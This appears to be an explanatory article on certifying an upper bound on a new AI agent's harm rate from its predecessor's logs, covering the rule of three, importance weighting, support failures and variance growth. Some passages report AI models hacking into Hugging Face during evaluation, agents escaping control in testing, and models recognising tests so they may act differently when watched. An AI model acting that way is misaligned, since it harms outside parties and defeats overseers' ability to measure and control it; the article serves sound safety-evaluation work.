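# Certifying a new AI agent's behaviour from its predecessor's logs

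## What does it mean to certify a new agent from its predecessor's logs?

Off-policy evaluation is a set of methods from statistics and machine learning that use records of one decision-making system to estimate how another would behave. A "policy" is the rule a system uses to choose its actions, and "off-policy" means that the records come from a different rule than the one under study. Researchers developed the methods in fields such as online advertising and medicine, where trying an untested rule on real customers or patients is expensive or dangerous. Developers of AI agents face the same problem each time they replace one model with the next. They may have millions of records of the old agent, and they want to know before release how often the new one will do harm.

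### Agents, runs and logs

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model takes a series of actions in some working environment. It reads a web page and clicks a button, or reads an error message and edits a file. Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents*, give the usual formal description. At turn t the agent receives an observation o_t, such as the text of a page or the output of a command. Together with everything before it, this makes up the history:

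h_t = (o_1, a_1, …, o_{t−1}, a_{t−1}, o_t)

The agent then draws an action a_t from its policy π(a_t | h_t), which gives the probability of each action after that history. The environment returns a new observation, and the cycle repeats until the task ends. In WebShop, a mock online store for testing agents, the observation is the current page plus a shopping instruction, and the action is a short text command such as a search or a click on the "buy" button.

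Language models usually produce text by random sampling, so the same agent given the same task may issue a safe command on one run and a destructive one on another. We therefore have to ask how often an agent does harm.

A run is one complete episode, from the first observation to the last action, and a log is a collection of runs. The predecessor is the agent that produced the log, and the candidate is the new agent that its developer hopes to release. In the technical literature, a run is called a "trajectory", the predecessor's policy is the "behaviour" or "logging" policy, and the candidate's policy is the "target" or "evaluation" policy.

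A harm label is a yes-or-no mark that a fixed procedure assigns to a run. The procedure is now often a second language model with written instructions. In June 2026 Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, described how OpenAI forecast the misbehaviour of its GPT-5 series. They froze the instructions to their graders before measuring anything and used the same graders on real traffic after release. If the graders had changed in between, nobody could have told whether a different rate came from the model or from the graders. They also concede that the graders may be imperfect, so the rates are, strictly, rates of what the graders flag.

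The developer sets the threshold for harm, and that choice can determine whether a log looks clean. SecurityBrief New Zealand reported in March 2026 that OpenAI had spent five months monitoring tens of millions of runs by its internal coding agents. No real conversation reached the highest severity level. About 1,000 set off moderate alerts, many because staff were deliberately trying to provoke bad behaviour.

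### The harm rate and the certificate

The harm rate of a policy π is the probability that a run contains a harmful act:

h(π) = P(a run produced by π receives the label "harmful")

That probability depends on both the agent and the tasks people give it, so a harm rate applies only to an agent doing a particular mix of work. A coding agent that works on toy projects will have a lower harm rate than the same agent with access to a bank's servers. The mix of tasks also changes over time, even for a stable product. Williams and colleagues found that, for the median category of misbehaviour, rates varied more while a single model was in service than from one model to the next, though updates to the system prompt (the standing instructions a developer gives the model) made the comparison less clear.

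A certificate is an upper bound on the candidate's harm rate that holds with a stated confidence under stated assumptions. In symbols, it is a number U, computed from data, such that

P(U ≥ h(candidate)) ≥ 1 − δ

where δ is the tolerated chance of error, commonly 0.05. The probability refers to the luck of the data. If a developer repeated the whole exercise many times with fresh data, U would fall below the true harm rate in no more than one repetition in twenty. Chandak, Shankar and Thomas (2021), in *High-Confidence Off-Policy (or Counterfactual) Variance Estimation*, use this definition of a confidence bound for the case at issue here, in which all the data come from the policy already in service.

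A point estimate is weaker because it is a single best guess with no guarantee. Suppose a candidate completes 1,000 runs without harm. The natural point estimate of its harm rate is zero, but the 95% upper bound, by a calculation given below, is about 3 in 1,000. Nobody should release an agent with access to important systems because of that zero estimate. Two papers on confidence intervals for untried policies make a similar case. *Bootstrapping with Models* (2016) calls a high predicted value insufficient and requires a bound that is correct with a confidence fixed in advance. *CoinDICE* (2020) warns of catastrophic consequences when people deploy policies without a confidence interval. An interval also shows when there is too little data. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats a narrow interval above the old policy's performance as a sign of safe deployment, and a wide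 one as a sign that the data cannot support a confident claim, though for harm only the upper end of the interval matters.

Ranking candidates is also different from certifying one. Much work on language-model agents, including that of Liu and colleagues, tests whether a method puts several candidates in the right order. A correct ranking helps a developer choose which of five versions to develop further. But a method that understated every candidate's harm rate tenfold would still rank them correctly, and the best of the five might be too dangerous to release.

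Certification concerns a single, given candidate, so the data need to cover only what that candidate does. Searching the same data for the best possible policy is harder, as *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* points out, because the data must then cover the behaviour of a policy nobody has yet found.

### Why old logs are attractive

The most direct way to measure a candidate's harm rate is to run it and count the harms. Liu and colleagues look for another method because every run takes computing time and some have side effects that nobody can reverse. Williams and colleagues warn that an unreleased agent evaluated on live systems may leak the data or do the damage that the evaluation was meant to forecast.

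In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had hacked into Hugging Face, an online repository of AI technology, during an evaluation (Fatimah, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*). California has since sued OpenAI, alleging that company officials told the state's attorney general they had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*).

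A developer can isolate the agent from the outside world during testing, but then the test may not resemble real work. Williams and colleagues asked a language model to tell test runs from ordinary use. It classified at least 98.9% of the runs from every conventional test suite as evaluations, compared with 5.38% of real conversations. An agent that can recognise tests this easily may act differently in them, and a low count of harmful runs would then be poor evidence of how it behaves in real use.

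Old logs avoid these problems. The developer has already paid for them, and reusing them doesn't add to any harm the runs caused. They record real requests in their real proportions, including odd ones that no test designer would think of. They can also be very large. Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations and roughly 120,000 runs of OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, by the company's own employees.

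### The benchmark: thirty thousand clean runs

Any method that relies on old logs has to compete with simply running the candidate, so it helps to know exactly what a live test would take. Suppose the candidate completes n independent runs and none is harmful. If its true harm rate is h, each run is harmless with probability 1 − h, and all n are harmless with probability (1 − h)^n. The larger h is, the less likely a clean record becomes. The 95% upper bound is the value of h at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

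(1 − h)^n = 0.05, so h = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so 0.05^(1/n) is about e^(−3/n). For large n, this is very close to 1 − 3/n, so h ≈ 3/n.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) brought it to surgeons' attention in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, crediting a 1983 paper by the Canadian statistician Hanley. Surgeons were then concluding that keyhole surgery was safe from series of operations with no deaths. Eypasch and colleagues applied the rule to published series in which no patient had lost a limb or died from an injured major blood vessel. Depending on the series, the data were compatible with a risk as high as 4 in 1,000 or 12 in 100. The approximation is good even for small samples. At n = 20 it gives 15%, and the exact answer is 14%.

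To certify a harm rate of at most 1 in 10,000 at 95% confidence, a developer needs 3/n ≤ 1/10,000, or about 30,000 runs with no harm (29,956 by the exact formula). At 99% confidence, the developer needs about 46,000. If one run is harmful, the 95% bound is about 4.7/n, so the developer needs about 47,000 runs in total. With two harmful runs, the total is about 63,000.

These figures assume that the runs are independent and the labels are correct. A thousand runs on the same repository with nearly the same request provide much less evidence than a thousand separate jobs. If the labelling procedure catches only a fraction s of harmful runs, then n runs with no detected harm bound the true rate at 3/(s·n). Missing half the harmful runs therefore doubles the number of runs needed, to 60,000.

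Williams and colleagues faced a version of this problem when they looked for new kinds of misbehaviour in about 700,000 samples of real traffic. The rule of three would give an upper bound of 0.4 per 100,000 on the rate of any kind that never appeared. They assumed, more cautiously, that their audit would be sure to notice a new kind only if it appeared at least ten times, and they allowed for as many as ten new kinds at once. These assumptions gave a threshold of 2.9 per 100,000, nearly seven times as high.

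Live testing is impractical for much rarer events. A failure that occurs once in 10 million runs has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a million runs, and a developer would need 30 million clean runs to certify that rate.

### A worked example: the coding agent and its successor

Suppose a developer has logs of 1,000,000 runs of a coding agent, none of them labelled harmful. Harm might mean deleting data the user wanted or publishing a password. The developer has trained a successor and must show, with 95% confidence, that the successor causes harm in at most 1 run in 10,000.

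By the rule of three, the log bounds the predecessor's harm rate at about 3 in 1,000,000. This is about 33 times lower than the maximum allowed for the successor, but the predecessor's result alone doesn't justify certifying the successor.

A predecessor's log is not enough on its own to certify anything about its successor. One possible successor is an exact copy of the predecessor. Another is a copy changed in one way, so that it deletes the backups to make room when the disk is full. If the disk fills up in one run out of a hundred, the second successor's harm rate is at least 1%, a hundred times the limit. The predecessor wrote the log before either successor existed, so the log is the same in both cases, and so is any bound computed from it alone. The same argument applies to any successor, including one that does harm in every run, so the only upper bound on the harm rate that holds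 for all of them is 100%.

The old rate may still be a decent informal guess, since successive models often resemble one another, though not always. Williams and colleagues report that in real ChatGPT traffic, hateful content appeared in 11.4 of every 100,000 responses from GPT-5, 38.0 from GPT-5.1, 17.8 from GPT-5.2 and 39.0 from GPT-5.4. For self-harm content, the rates for the same four models were 5.6, 5.5, 5.0 and 3.7. An observer could not have known from GPT-5's two rates which one was about to triple. Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour studied changed in frequency by a factor of 1.5 or more.

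The predecessor's logs lack information about the successor itself, but the developer has access to the successor. The developer can compute the probability that the successor would take any recorded action, and can have it write responses without giving it access to a live system. Even then, Chandak and colleagues note that if the log contains no run that the new policy could have produced, it offers little or no information about what that policy would do. A clear example is a successor with a tool that the predecessor never had.

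There are three ways to combine the old log with the new agent:

- Reweighting keeps the recorded runs whole and counts each one more or less heavily according to how likely the candidate would have been to produce it.
- Replay gives the candidate the opening part of a recorded conversation or task and lets it produce the next response, which the graders then label.
- Simulation uses the log to train a model of the environment, so that the candidate can complete whole runs inside that model without touching the real one.

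## How does importance weighting turn old logs into an estimate for a new agent?

Importance weighting weights each logged run by how likely the candidate is to take the same actions, relative to the predecessor. If the candidate is five times as likely to take them, the run counts five times, and if it is half as likely, the run counts half. The developer doesn't need to know how users, websites or servers behave, because both agents face the same ones and their influence cancels out.

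### Why the environment cancels

A run's probability is a chain of factors that alternates between the environment and the agent. For a run of two turns it is

P(run) = p(o_1) · π(a_1 | h_1) · p(o_2 | h_1, a_1) · π(a_2 | h_2)

The p factors are the environment's probabilities, such as the probability that a user makes a particular request or that a command produces a particular output. The π factors are the agent's probabilities of taking particular actions. Each additional turn in a run adds one factor of each kind. An action is a string of tokens, the words or word fragments that a language model produces one at a time, so each π factor is a product of token probabilities.

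Write π_old for the predecessor and π_new for the candidate. Dividing the run's probability under the candidate by its probability under the predecessor removes every p factor, because the same ones appear above and below the line. What remains is the importance weight:

W = [π_new(a_1 | h_1) / π_old(a_1 | h_1)] × … × [π_new(a_T | h_T) / π_old(a_T | h_T)]

Liu and colleagues derive this cancellation for language-model agents. It holds even if the environment has parts that neither agent sees, such as files on a server that they never open, because these parts affect only the p factors.

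Now let Y be the harm label, 1 for a harmful run and 0 for any other. The candidate's harm rate is the sum, over all possible runs, of the run's probability times its label. Multiplying and dividing by the predecessor's probability changes nothing, but it turns the sum into an average over the predecessor's runs:

h(candidate) = Σ P_new(run) · Y(run)

= Σ P_old(run) · [P_new(run) / P_old(run)] · Y(run)

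= the predecessor's average of W · Y

The log is a sample of the predecessor's runs. The developer can therefore compute W · Y for each one and take the mean.

For the coding agent with a million clean runs, every Y in the log is zero, so every product is zero and the estimate is zero for any successor. Only an upper bound, which allows for harms the log missed, can differ between successors.

### One decision by hand

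In this example with invented numbers, the coding agent's disk filled up in 1,000 logged runs. The agent can ask the user what to do, clear a cache of temporary files, or delete old backups. To keep the arithmetic simple, the action counts exactly match the predecessor's probabilities.

| Action | Predecessor's probability | Candidate's probability | Weight | Logged runs | Harmful runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
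| Ask the user | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 800 | 0 |
| Clear the cache | 0.15 | 0.15 | 1 | 150 | 6 |
| Delete old backups | 0.05 | 0.25 | 5 | 50 | 20 |

The predecessor did harm in 26 runs out of 1,000, or 2.6%. The weighted total for the candidate is 6 × 1 + 20 × 5 = 106, which gives a harm rate of 10.6%.

Clearing the cache does harm 4% of the time and deleting backups 40% of the time, so a direct calculation gives the candidate's harm rate as 0.15 × 0.04 + 0.25 × 0.40 = 0.106. The weighted average gives the same number without anyone running the candidate. The 4% and 40% come from the environment, because they depend on whether the user needed the files, and the method works only if they are the same for both agents.

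The weighted estimate is less precise than a live test of the same size. Its standard error is about 2.2 percentage points, compared with about 1.0 for 1,000 live runs of the candidate. Twenty runs supply nearly all of the weighted total, so the estimate changes a lot if a log happens to contain a few more or fewer of them.

### Two decisions

Suppose each run continues, and the agent next decides whether to test its code before merging it. The predecessor skips the tests with probability 0.2 and the candidate with probability 0.5, whatever happened earlier. The ratio is 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 for skipping the tests and 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 for running them.

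The weight of a whole run is the product of its two ratios. A run in which the agent deletes the backups and then skips the tests has a weight of 5 × 2.5 = 12.5. If it asks the user and then runs the tests, the weight is 0.75 × 0.625, or about 0.47.

The weights still average 1 over the predecessor's runs. For the testing decision, the average ratio is 0.2 × 2.5 + 0.8 × 0.625 = 1. The average is 1 at every decision because the predecessor's probabilities cancel and leave the candidate's, which add up to 1. But the largest weight has risen from 5 to 12.5, and it tends to keep rising as runs get longer.

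### Three ways to take the average

The plain weighted average divides the weighted total by the number of runs:

(W_1·Y_1 + … + W_n·Y_n) / n

The plain estimate is unbiased, meaning that it would be right on average over many repetitions, but it can be absurd in a single small log. Suppose the disk fills up in ten runs, and the agent asks the user in seven and harmfully deletes backups in three. The plain estimate of the harm rate is then 15/10, or 150%.

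The self-normalised average divides by the sum of the weights instead:

(W_1·Y_1 + … + W_n·Y_n) / (W_1 + … + W_n)

For the same ten runs, this estimate is 15/20.25, or 74%. It always stays between 0 and 100%, but it is biased. In a log of one run, the weight cancels and the estimate is that run's label, which on average gives the predecessor's 2.6% rather than the candidate's 10.6%. The bias shrinks as the log grows, and with 1,000 runs it is only about 0.03 percentage points here. When the heaviest weights fall on harmful runs, the bias makes the estimate too low, so the candidate looks safer than it is.

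Self-normalising also helps less with rare harms than people often expect. In the 1,000-run example, it lowers the standard error only from 2.2 to 2.0 percentage points. Most of the error comes from chance variation in how many heavily weighted harmful runs the log contains, and dividing by the total weight does little to reduce it.

Per-decision weighting uses only the ratios up to and including the harmful act. Suppose an agent does harm by deleting backups and then decides whether to run the tests. The whole-run weight is 12.5 if it skips the tests and 3.125 if it runs them. Across the logged runs, these weights average to 5, the ratio for the deletion alone, so the later ratio only adds noise. Using 5 in both cases reduces the average squared weight of these runs from 39 to 25. *The Replay Gap* (2026), a study of switching between models partway through a task, lists per-decision weighting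 among the standard corrections for logged runs.

The ratios after the first harmful act can be left out only if the graders mark where that act occurs and nothing the agent does afterwards can change the label. If the graders excuse an agent that restores the backups ten minutes later, the later ratios have to stay in.

The weight must include the ratios for all the actions before the harmful act, although methods for training language models often leave out similar ratios. *FlashREINFORCE* (2026) describes one such method and explains that single-token ratios correct the agent's choice at each recorded history, while the histories themselves still come from the old agent. Suppose that skipping the tests does harm only when the backups are gone. The candidate is 2.5 times as likely as the old agent to skip the tests and five times as likely to have deleted the backups, so the correct weight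 is 2.5 × 5 = 12.5.

Jiang and Li (2016), in *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, report that point estimates usually combine per-decision weights with self-normalisation. Their method combines the weights with a model's predictions to reduce the variance. The plain and per-decision averages are easier to use for a certificate, because each is a mean of independent terms and standard bounds apply to such means.

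### A test on human feedback

Human judgements are expensive to collect, so there is good reason to reuse them. In *Off-Policy Evaluation from Logged Human Feedback*, Bhargava, Jain and colleagues (2024) asked whether people's rankings of one language model's responses could be used to evaluate another model. In their setting, a model gives a ranked list of responses to a query, and people reorder the list by preference. The model's score is the proportion of queries for which people also rank its top response first.

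The plain estimator weights each logged list by the ratio of the two models' probabilities of producing that list in that order. Bhargava and colleagues prove that this estimator is unbiased, but warn that its variance can be high when the models differ greatly. They improve on it by using their model of human choice, in which people's preferences depend on which responses are in the list but not on their order. The weight can therefore be the ratio of the probabilities of producing the same set of responses in any order. If every list contains every possible response, both models produce that set with certainty and the weight is 1.

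In tests on synthetic problems with seven possible responses, some lists contained all seven, which allowed 5,040 possible orders. On those lists, plain weighting did worse than every other method, while weighting by sets did well.

This setting is simpler than certifying an agent, because each query is a single decision with a handful of possible responses, while an agent may write thousands of tokens over many turns. To apply the method to a language model, Bhargava and colleagues propose keeping only the most frequent responses to each query and rescaling their probabilities to add up to 1. That may be reasonable for measuring preferences, but it could remove the rare responses that a harm certificate is about, such as one that appears once in 10,000 attempts.

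### Support, and how sampling settings destroy it

The derivation divides by the predecessor's probability of a run, which is impossible if that probability is zero. The support condition rules this out by requiring that the predecessor could have produced every run the candidate can. Strictly, the condition only has to hold for harmful runs, because harmless ones add nothing to the total, but nobody knows in advance which of the runs the predecessor could not have produced would be harmful.

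Sampling settings can remove support, even though a language model normally gives every token in its vocabulary some positive probability. At temperature zero, the model always produces its most probable token, so every other token has zero probability. Top-p sampling keeps the most probable tokens until their probabilities add up to a chosen total p, and discards the rest. *Stale but Stable* (2026) points out that the discarded tokens then have zero probability under the policy that generated the data.

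Suppose the predecessor in the disk example had used top-p sampling with p = 0.95, and that each action is a single token. The probabilities of asking the user and clearing the cache already add up to 0.95, so the predecessor would never delete backups. The only harm in its log would come from clearing the cache, so the weighted estimate for the candidate would be about 0.6%, while the candidate's true harm rate would still be 10.6%. Missing support can only make the estimate too low, because the runs it leaves out could only have added harm.

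The average weight gives some warning. It should be 1, but in this log it would be 0.75, and the missing 0.25 is the candidate's probability of deleting the backups. Self-normalising hides this shortfall because it rescales the weights to average 1. For rare behaviour, the shortfall is also too small to detect. If 1 in 10,000 of the candidate's runs included something the predecessor never did, the average weight would fall to 0.9999, a change far smaller than the ordinary variation in most logs.

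*Stale but Stable* describes two remedies used in training. One is to apply the old policy's cut-off to the new policy as well, so that neither can produce the discarded tokens. For certification, this would change the candidate, so the developer would have to release it with the same restriction and run the predecessor beside it to find out which tokens to block. The other is to turn off the cut-off when generating the data, which is simple but cannot fix logs that already exist.

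Even when support holds in theory, a log may contain nothing useful. For example, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), a report by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), covers the institute's hardest simulated company network, in which it had planted no deliberate way in. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol never compromised the network, while the later GPT-6 Astra compromised it in every completed run. There were 11 completed runs, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

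Suppose a developer had tried to predict GPT-6 Astra's success rate from GPT-5.6 Sol's runs. Sol's logs contained no successes to reweight, so the estimate would have been 0%, but Astra succeeded in 11 out of 11 attempts. Sol may have had a tiny probability of entering the right sequence of commands, but no log of realistic size would include such a run. Constantin also reports that the newer models built or repaired their own tools, which the institute had not seen before in its simulated networks. The institute had disabled the models' safeguards, so its results show what the models can do, not how often they would do it in public use.

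### Getting the probabilities right

The denominator of each ratio must be the probability with which the predecessor actually drew the token. A log that contains only text is therefore not enough, and *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026) notes that the software generating the text must return the probabilities it used at the time.

Even a recorded probability may be the wrong one. Li, Zhou and Lan (2026), in *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, warn that top-p sampling can make the reported probability differ from the one that drew the token. In the disk example with p = 0.95, top-p sampling discards the deletion, which raises the probability of asking the user to 0.80/0.95 ≈ 0.84, but the software might still report 0.80.

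A developer that still has the old model could recompute its probabilities, but they may not match the original ones. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) compares text-generation software with training software, using the same model parameters and text. The average difference was small, but for some tokens the log-probabilities differed by nearly 1.0, which changes a ratio by a factor of about 2.7. In one example, the generation software continued "The problem states" with "that", while the training software gave a higher probability to a colon and a new line.

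Small errors in the log-probabilities matter because their effects multiply over a run. If each log-probability were off by 0.001 in the same direction, the weight of a 10,000-token run would be wrong by a factor of e^10, or about 22,000. Errors in random directions would largely cancel.

Liu and colleagues say the old probabilities are often unavailable because the model is closed, its developer has deleted it, or its tokeniser is hidden. A developer replacing its own agent is better placed, provided it saved the probabilities and recorded which version produced each run. If several versions contributed to the log, the denominator for each run must use the probabilities of the version that produced it.

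The tokeniser, the program that divides text into tokens, can also cause problems. The word "backups" might be one token or two ("back" and "ups"). Li and colleagues note that converting recorded text back into tokens may produce a different sequence from the original, and recommend keeping the original token numbers. This is enough if both agents use the same tokeniser. If the candidate has a new one, it may be unable to produce the recorded tokens even though it could write the same text. The developer then has to compare the probability each agent gives the text, summed over every way its tokeniser could divide it.

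### Reasoning that nobody sees

Many agents write out their reasoning before they act, and the log may keep this text even if no user ever reads it. The action depends on the reasoning, so the reasoning belongs in the ratio. If z is the reasoning at some turn and h is the history before it, the ratio for that turn is

[π_new(z | h) / π_old(z | h)] × [π_new(a | h, z) / π_old(a | h, z)]

This leaves the plain estimate unbiased but can make it much noisier. Suppose both agents delete backups equally often and differ only in how they begin their reasoning. The predecessor starts with "Let me check" nine times out of ten and with "The disk is full" otherwise, while the candidate does the reverse. Each logged run then gets a weight of 1/9 or 9 depending on its opening words, even though the agents are equally dangerous.

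Discarding the reasoning doesn't solve the problem, because the exact ratio for the action alone requires the action's total probability over every piece of reasoning that could have led to it, and there are far too many to list. The developer could approximate that total by sampling many pieces of reasoning from each model for the same history, but this adds a new source of error, which is worst for rare actions.

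### The same world, and no hidden information

The environment's factors cancel only if the environment stays the same. If a website changes its checkout page, or users bring riskier jobs to an agent they believe is more capable, the weighted log describes how the candidate would have behaved under the old conditions. Williams and colleagues observed drift while a single model was in service, which suggests that this problem is common. A new tool is worse, because runs that use it have no support in the old logs. A new system prompt is easier to handle, because the developer can include it when computing the candidate's probabilities.

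The log must also contain everything that influenced the predecessor's choices and could affect the outcome. Suppose the predecessor deleted backups only when a note, missing from the log, showed that a second copy existed. All 50 logged deletions would then be harmless. The candidate can't see the note and deletes backups regardless. If 40% of users have no second copy, its true harm rate is again 10.6%, but the weighted log gives 0.6%. Statisticians call this unmeasured confounding. In a real agent, the missing note might be a memory file, a retrieved document, or a human supervisor's approval.

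Finally, the developer must not have used the same runs to build the candidate. Jiang and Li state this as a condition for the weighted estimate to be unbiased. It is easy to break because a predecessor's logs are obvious training material for its successor. If a developer trains the candidate to avoid the 26 harmful runs in the disk example, the candidate's probability of repeating those exact runs falls towards zero, and so do their weights and the estimated harm rate. The candidate may still delete backups with a slightly different command. To prevent this, the developer has to set aside part of the log before training begins and use only that part for the estimate.

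## Why does the variance explode as runs get longer?

A log can meet all of these conditions and still give a useless estimate. Every decision multiplies a run's weight by another ratio. Over long runs, the weights spread out until most are close to zero and a few are in the thousands.

### How the second moment grows

The second moment of the weights is the average of W² over the predecessor's runs. Because the weights average 1, it equals 1 plus their variance. It is 1 if the two agents are identical and larger if they differ.

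In the disk example, the ratios for the three actions are 0.75, 1 and 5, so the second moment is

0.80 × 0.75² + 0.15 × 1² + 0.05 × 5² = 1.85

For the decision about testing, it is 0.2 × 2.5² + 0.8 × 0.625² ≈ 1.56. The two decisions are independent, so the second moment for the whole run is the product, about 2.89. For T independent steps with second moments m_1 to m_T, the rule is

average of W² = m_1 × m_2 × … × m_T

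The average weight, by contrast, stays at 1 however long the run.

Suppose a run has 200 steps and each has a second moment of 1.05. A small difference between the agents can produce this, for example if the predecessor chooses one of two options half the time and the candidate chooses it 61% of the time. Over the whole run, the second moment is 1.05^200, or about 17,000. If the candidate instead chooses the option 55% of the time, the second moment is 1.01 per step and only about 7 over the whole run.

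When the outcome is unrelated to the weights, the self-normalised average of n logged runs is about as precise as the average of n/M live runs, where M is the second moment of the weights. The table shows how many live runs would match the precision of a million logged runs.

| Second moment per step | 50 steps | 200 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.001 | 951,000 runs | 819,000 runs | 368,000 runs |
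| 1.01 | 608,000 runs | 137,000 runs | 48 runs |
| 1.05 | 87,000 runs | 58 runs | less than one run |

If each step is a single token, the agents have to be much closer still. To keep the total at about 7 over a run of 10,000 tokens, the second moment per token can be no more than about 1.0002. Finding out how close two real language models are requires measuring them.

The growth doesn't require independent steps. The second moment after t steps is the average of W_{t−1}² × m(h_t), where W_{t−1} is the weight so far and m(h_t) is the second moment of the next ratio after history h_t. Since m(h_t) is never below 1, the second moment of the weight can't fall as the run gets longer. If m(h_t) is at least 1.05 after every history, the second moment after 200 steps is at least 17,000. Steps at which the agents have identical probabilities leave it unchanged, so the variance can stay low over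 a long run if the agents differ at only a few steps.

### Leaving out the end of the run

Per-decision weighting avoids part of this growth by using only the ratios up to the harmful act. *Rethinking Importance Sampling in LLM Policy Optimization* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) proves that the weight of a whole sequence has a larger variance than the weight of its opening part whenever the agents differ later on. The later ratios don't correct anything, but their average square is above 1, so they increase the second moment.

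With a per-step figure of 1.05, the weight's second moment is 2.7 up to step 20, about 6,500 up to step 180, and 17,000 over all 200 steps. Counting only the steps up to a harmful act therefore gives a large reduction when the harm comes early and a modest one when it comes at the end of a long task. Zhang and colleagues were interested in training, where every token needs its own weight and the reduction is largest for early tokens.

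### Effective sample size

The usual summary of how much a weighted log is worth is the effective sample size:

ESS = (W_1 + … + W_n)² / (W_1² + … + W_n²)

The effective sample size is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. It equals n if all the weights are equal and is close to 1 if one run has nearly all the weight. In the ten-run log from the disk example, seven runs had a weight of 0.75 and three had a weight of 5. The weights sum to 20.25 and their squares to about 78.9, so the effective sample size is 20.25²/78.9, or about 5.2. In a large enough log, it approaches n divided by the second moment given in the table. Survey statisticians call the ratio of actual to effective sample size a design effect.

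"Large enough" is a serious restriction, because the formula uses only the weights that happen to be in the log. A rough model of the weights shows what it can miss. The logarithm of a run's weight W is a sum of many per-step terms, so over a long run it often roughly follows a bell curve, which makes the weights roughly log-normal. If v is the variance of log W, then log W must have mean −v/2 for the weights to average 1, and the second moment of the weights is e^v. A second moment of 17,000 corresponds to v ≈ 9.8.

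With these weights, the median logged run counts for less than a hundredth of a run. About one run in 1,100 has a weight above roughly 130, and these runs carry half of the total weight. Half of the second moment comes from runs with weights above 2 million, which the predecessor produces about once in 5 billion attempts. A log of a million runs will almost certainly contain none of them, so its measured effective sample size will typically be several hundred, although the true figure is 58.

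In a simpler but worse case, the predecessor publishes a password in 1 run in 10 million, the candidate does so in 1 in 1,000, and the agents are otherwise identical. A run with a published password has a weight of 10,000, but a log of a million runs has about a 90% chance of containing none. If it contains none, every weight is 0.999, and the effective sample size is the full one million. The estimated harm rate is zero, although the candidate's true rate is ten times the limit of 1 in 10,000. The average weight is only 0.001 below 1, a gap too small to notice in a real log.

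Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, examine the related practice of estimating the variance from the data and stopping when it looks small. They prove that for any chosen tolerance, there is a sample size by which the estimated variance will very probably have fallen below the tolerance, and that this size is the same however different the two distributions are. The size in their proof is about 10^303 for a tolerance of 0.1, so the theorem matters mainly in principle. They also give a practical example, equivalent to 100 yes-or-no choices where the probability of yes is 50% for the old agent and 70% for the new one. The estimated standard error stayed fairly small up to a million samples, even when the actual error was large.

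They suggest looking instead at the expected share of the total weight held by the heaviest run, and trusting the estimate only if that share is small, say below 1%. In their example, this measure did detect the problem. But they also describe a case like the published password, where the sample misses the one decisive outcome and the largest share looks fine. No statistic computed from the recorded weights alone can rule this out.

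### How many runs are enough?

The second moment can also exaggerate the problem, since it may depend on runs so rare that they hardly ever affect an actual estimate. Chatterjee and Diaconis show that the sample needed is often closer to the exponential of the KL divergence. The KL divergence is the average of log W over the candidate's runs:

L = the candidate's average of log W

If the candidate's typical run has a weight of about e^L, the predecessor produces runs of that kind about e^L times less often than the candidate does. So the log must contain roughly e^L runs to include a fair sample of the candidate's normal behaviour.

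Their theorem requires log W to be concentrated around L when the candidate generates the runs. If log W typically fluctuates by s, a sample of well over e^(L+s) runs is enough, and a sample of well under e^(L−s) runs is too small, meaning that the average weight will probably fall short of 1. Fewer logged runs might be enough for outcomes that occur mostly in lightly weighted runs. The same threshold applies to the self-normalised average. Below it, the estimate for a harm confined to the heaviest runs can be zero even if almost every run of the candidate does that harm.

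For log-normal weights, L is v/2, so e^L is the square root of the second moment.

| Case | Second moment | e^L |
|---|---|---|
| 200 steps at 1.01, log-normal | 7.3 | 2.7 |
| 200 steps at 1.05, log-normal | 17,000 | 130 |
| 100 choices, 50% against 70% | 2.8 million | 3,700 |

The sample size needed also depends on the fluctuations. In the 1.05 case, s is about 3.1, and each additional s multiplies the sample size by about 23. A log of a million runs is nearly three such steps above e^L, so it would usually give a decent estimate for a common outcome, even though it is equivalent to only 58 runs by the second moment.

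A certificate needs a usable error bound, not just an estimate that is usually accurate enough. The theorem gives only the order of magnitude of the sample, and Chatterjee and Diaconis say they did not try to find the kind of bounds practitioners need. *Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size* (2016) describes the most extreme case, where the second moment is infinite and so is the mean squared error, yet the average absolute error may be moderate. The developer also can't read L directly from the log, because an estimate of L from logged runs is itself a weighted average and is likely to go wrong in the same way.

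### The variance that matters for a harm rate

The discussion so far concerns the weights alone, but a harm estimate averages W · Y, the weight times the harm label, so harmless runs contribute zero however heavy they are. The variance of the plain estimate is

(predecessor's average of W²·Y − h²) / n

where h is the candidate's harm rate. One of the two factors of W turns the predecessor's average into the candidate's, so the expression becomes

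h × (w − h) / n

where w is the average weight of the candidate's harmful runs. A live test of n runs has a variance of h × (1 − h)/n. For rare harms, n logged runs are therefore worth about n/w live ones. What counts is how much more often the candidate produces its harmful runs than the predecessor did.

This can work in the developer's favour. Suppose the two agents in the disk example are swapped, so that the predecessor deletes backups 25% of the time and the candidate only 5%. The candidate's harm rate is then 2.6%. Harmful deletions in the log have a weight of 0.2, and 1,000 logged runs give a standard error of 0.31 percentage points, compared with 0.50 for a live test of 1,000 runs. The log gives a more precise estimate because it contains five times as many harmful deletions as the live test would. It may therefore be very informative about harms that the new agent causes less often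 than its predecessor did.

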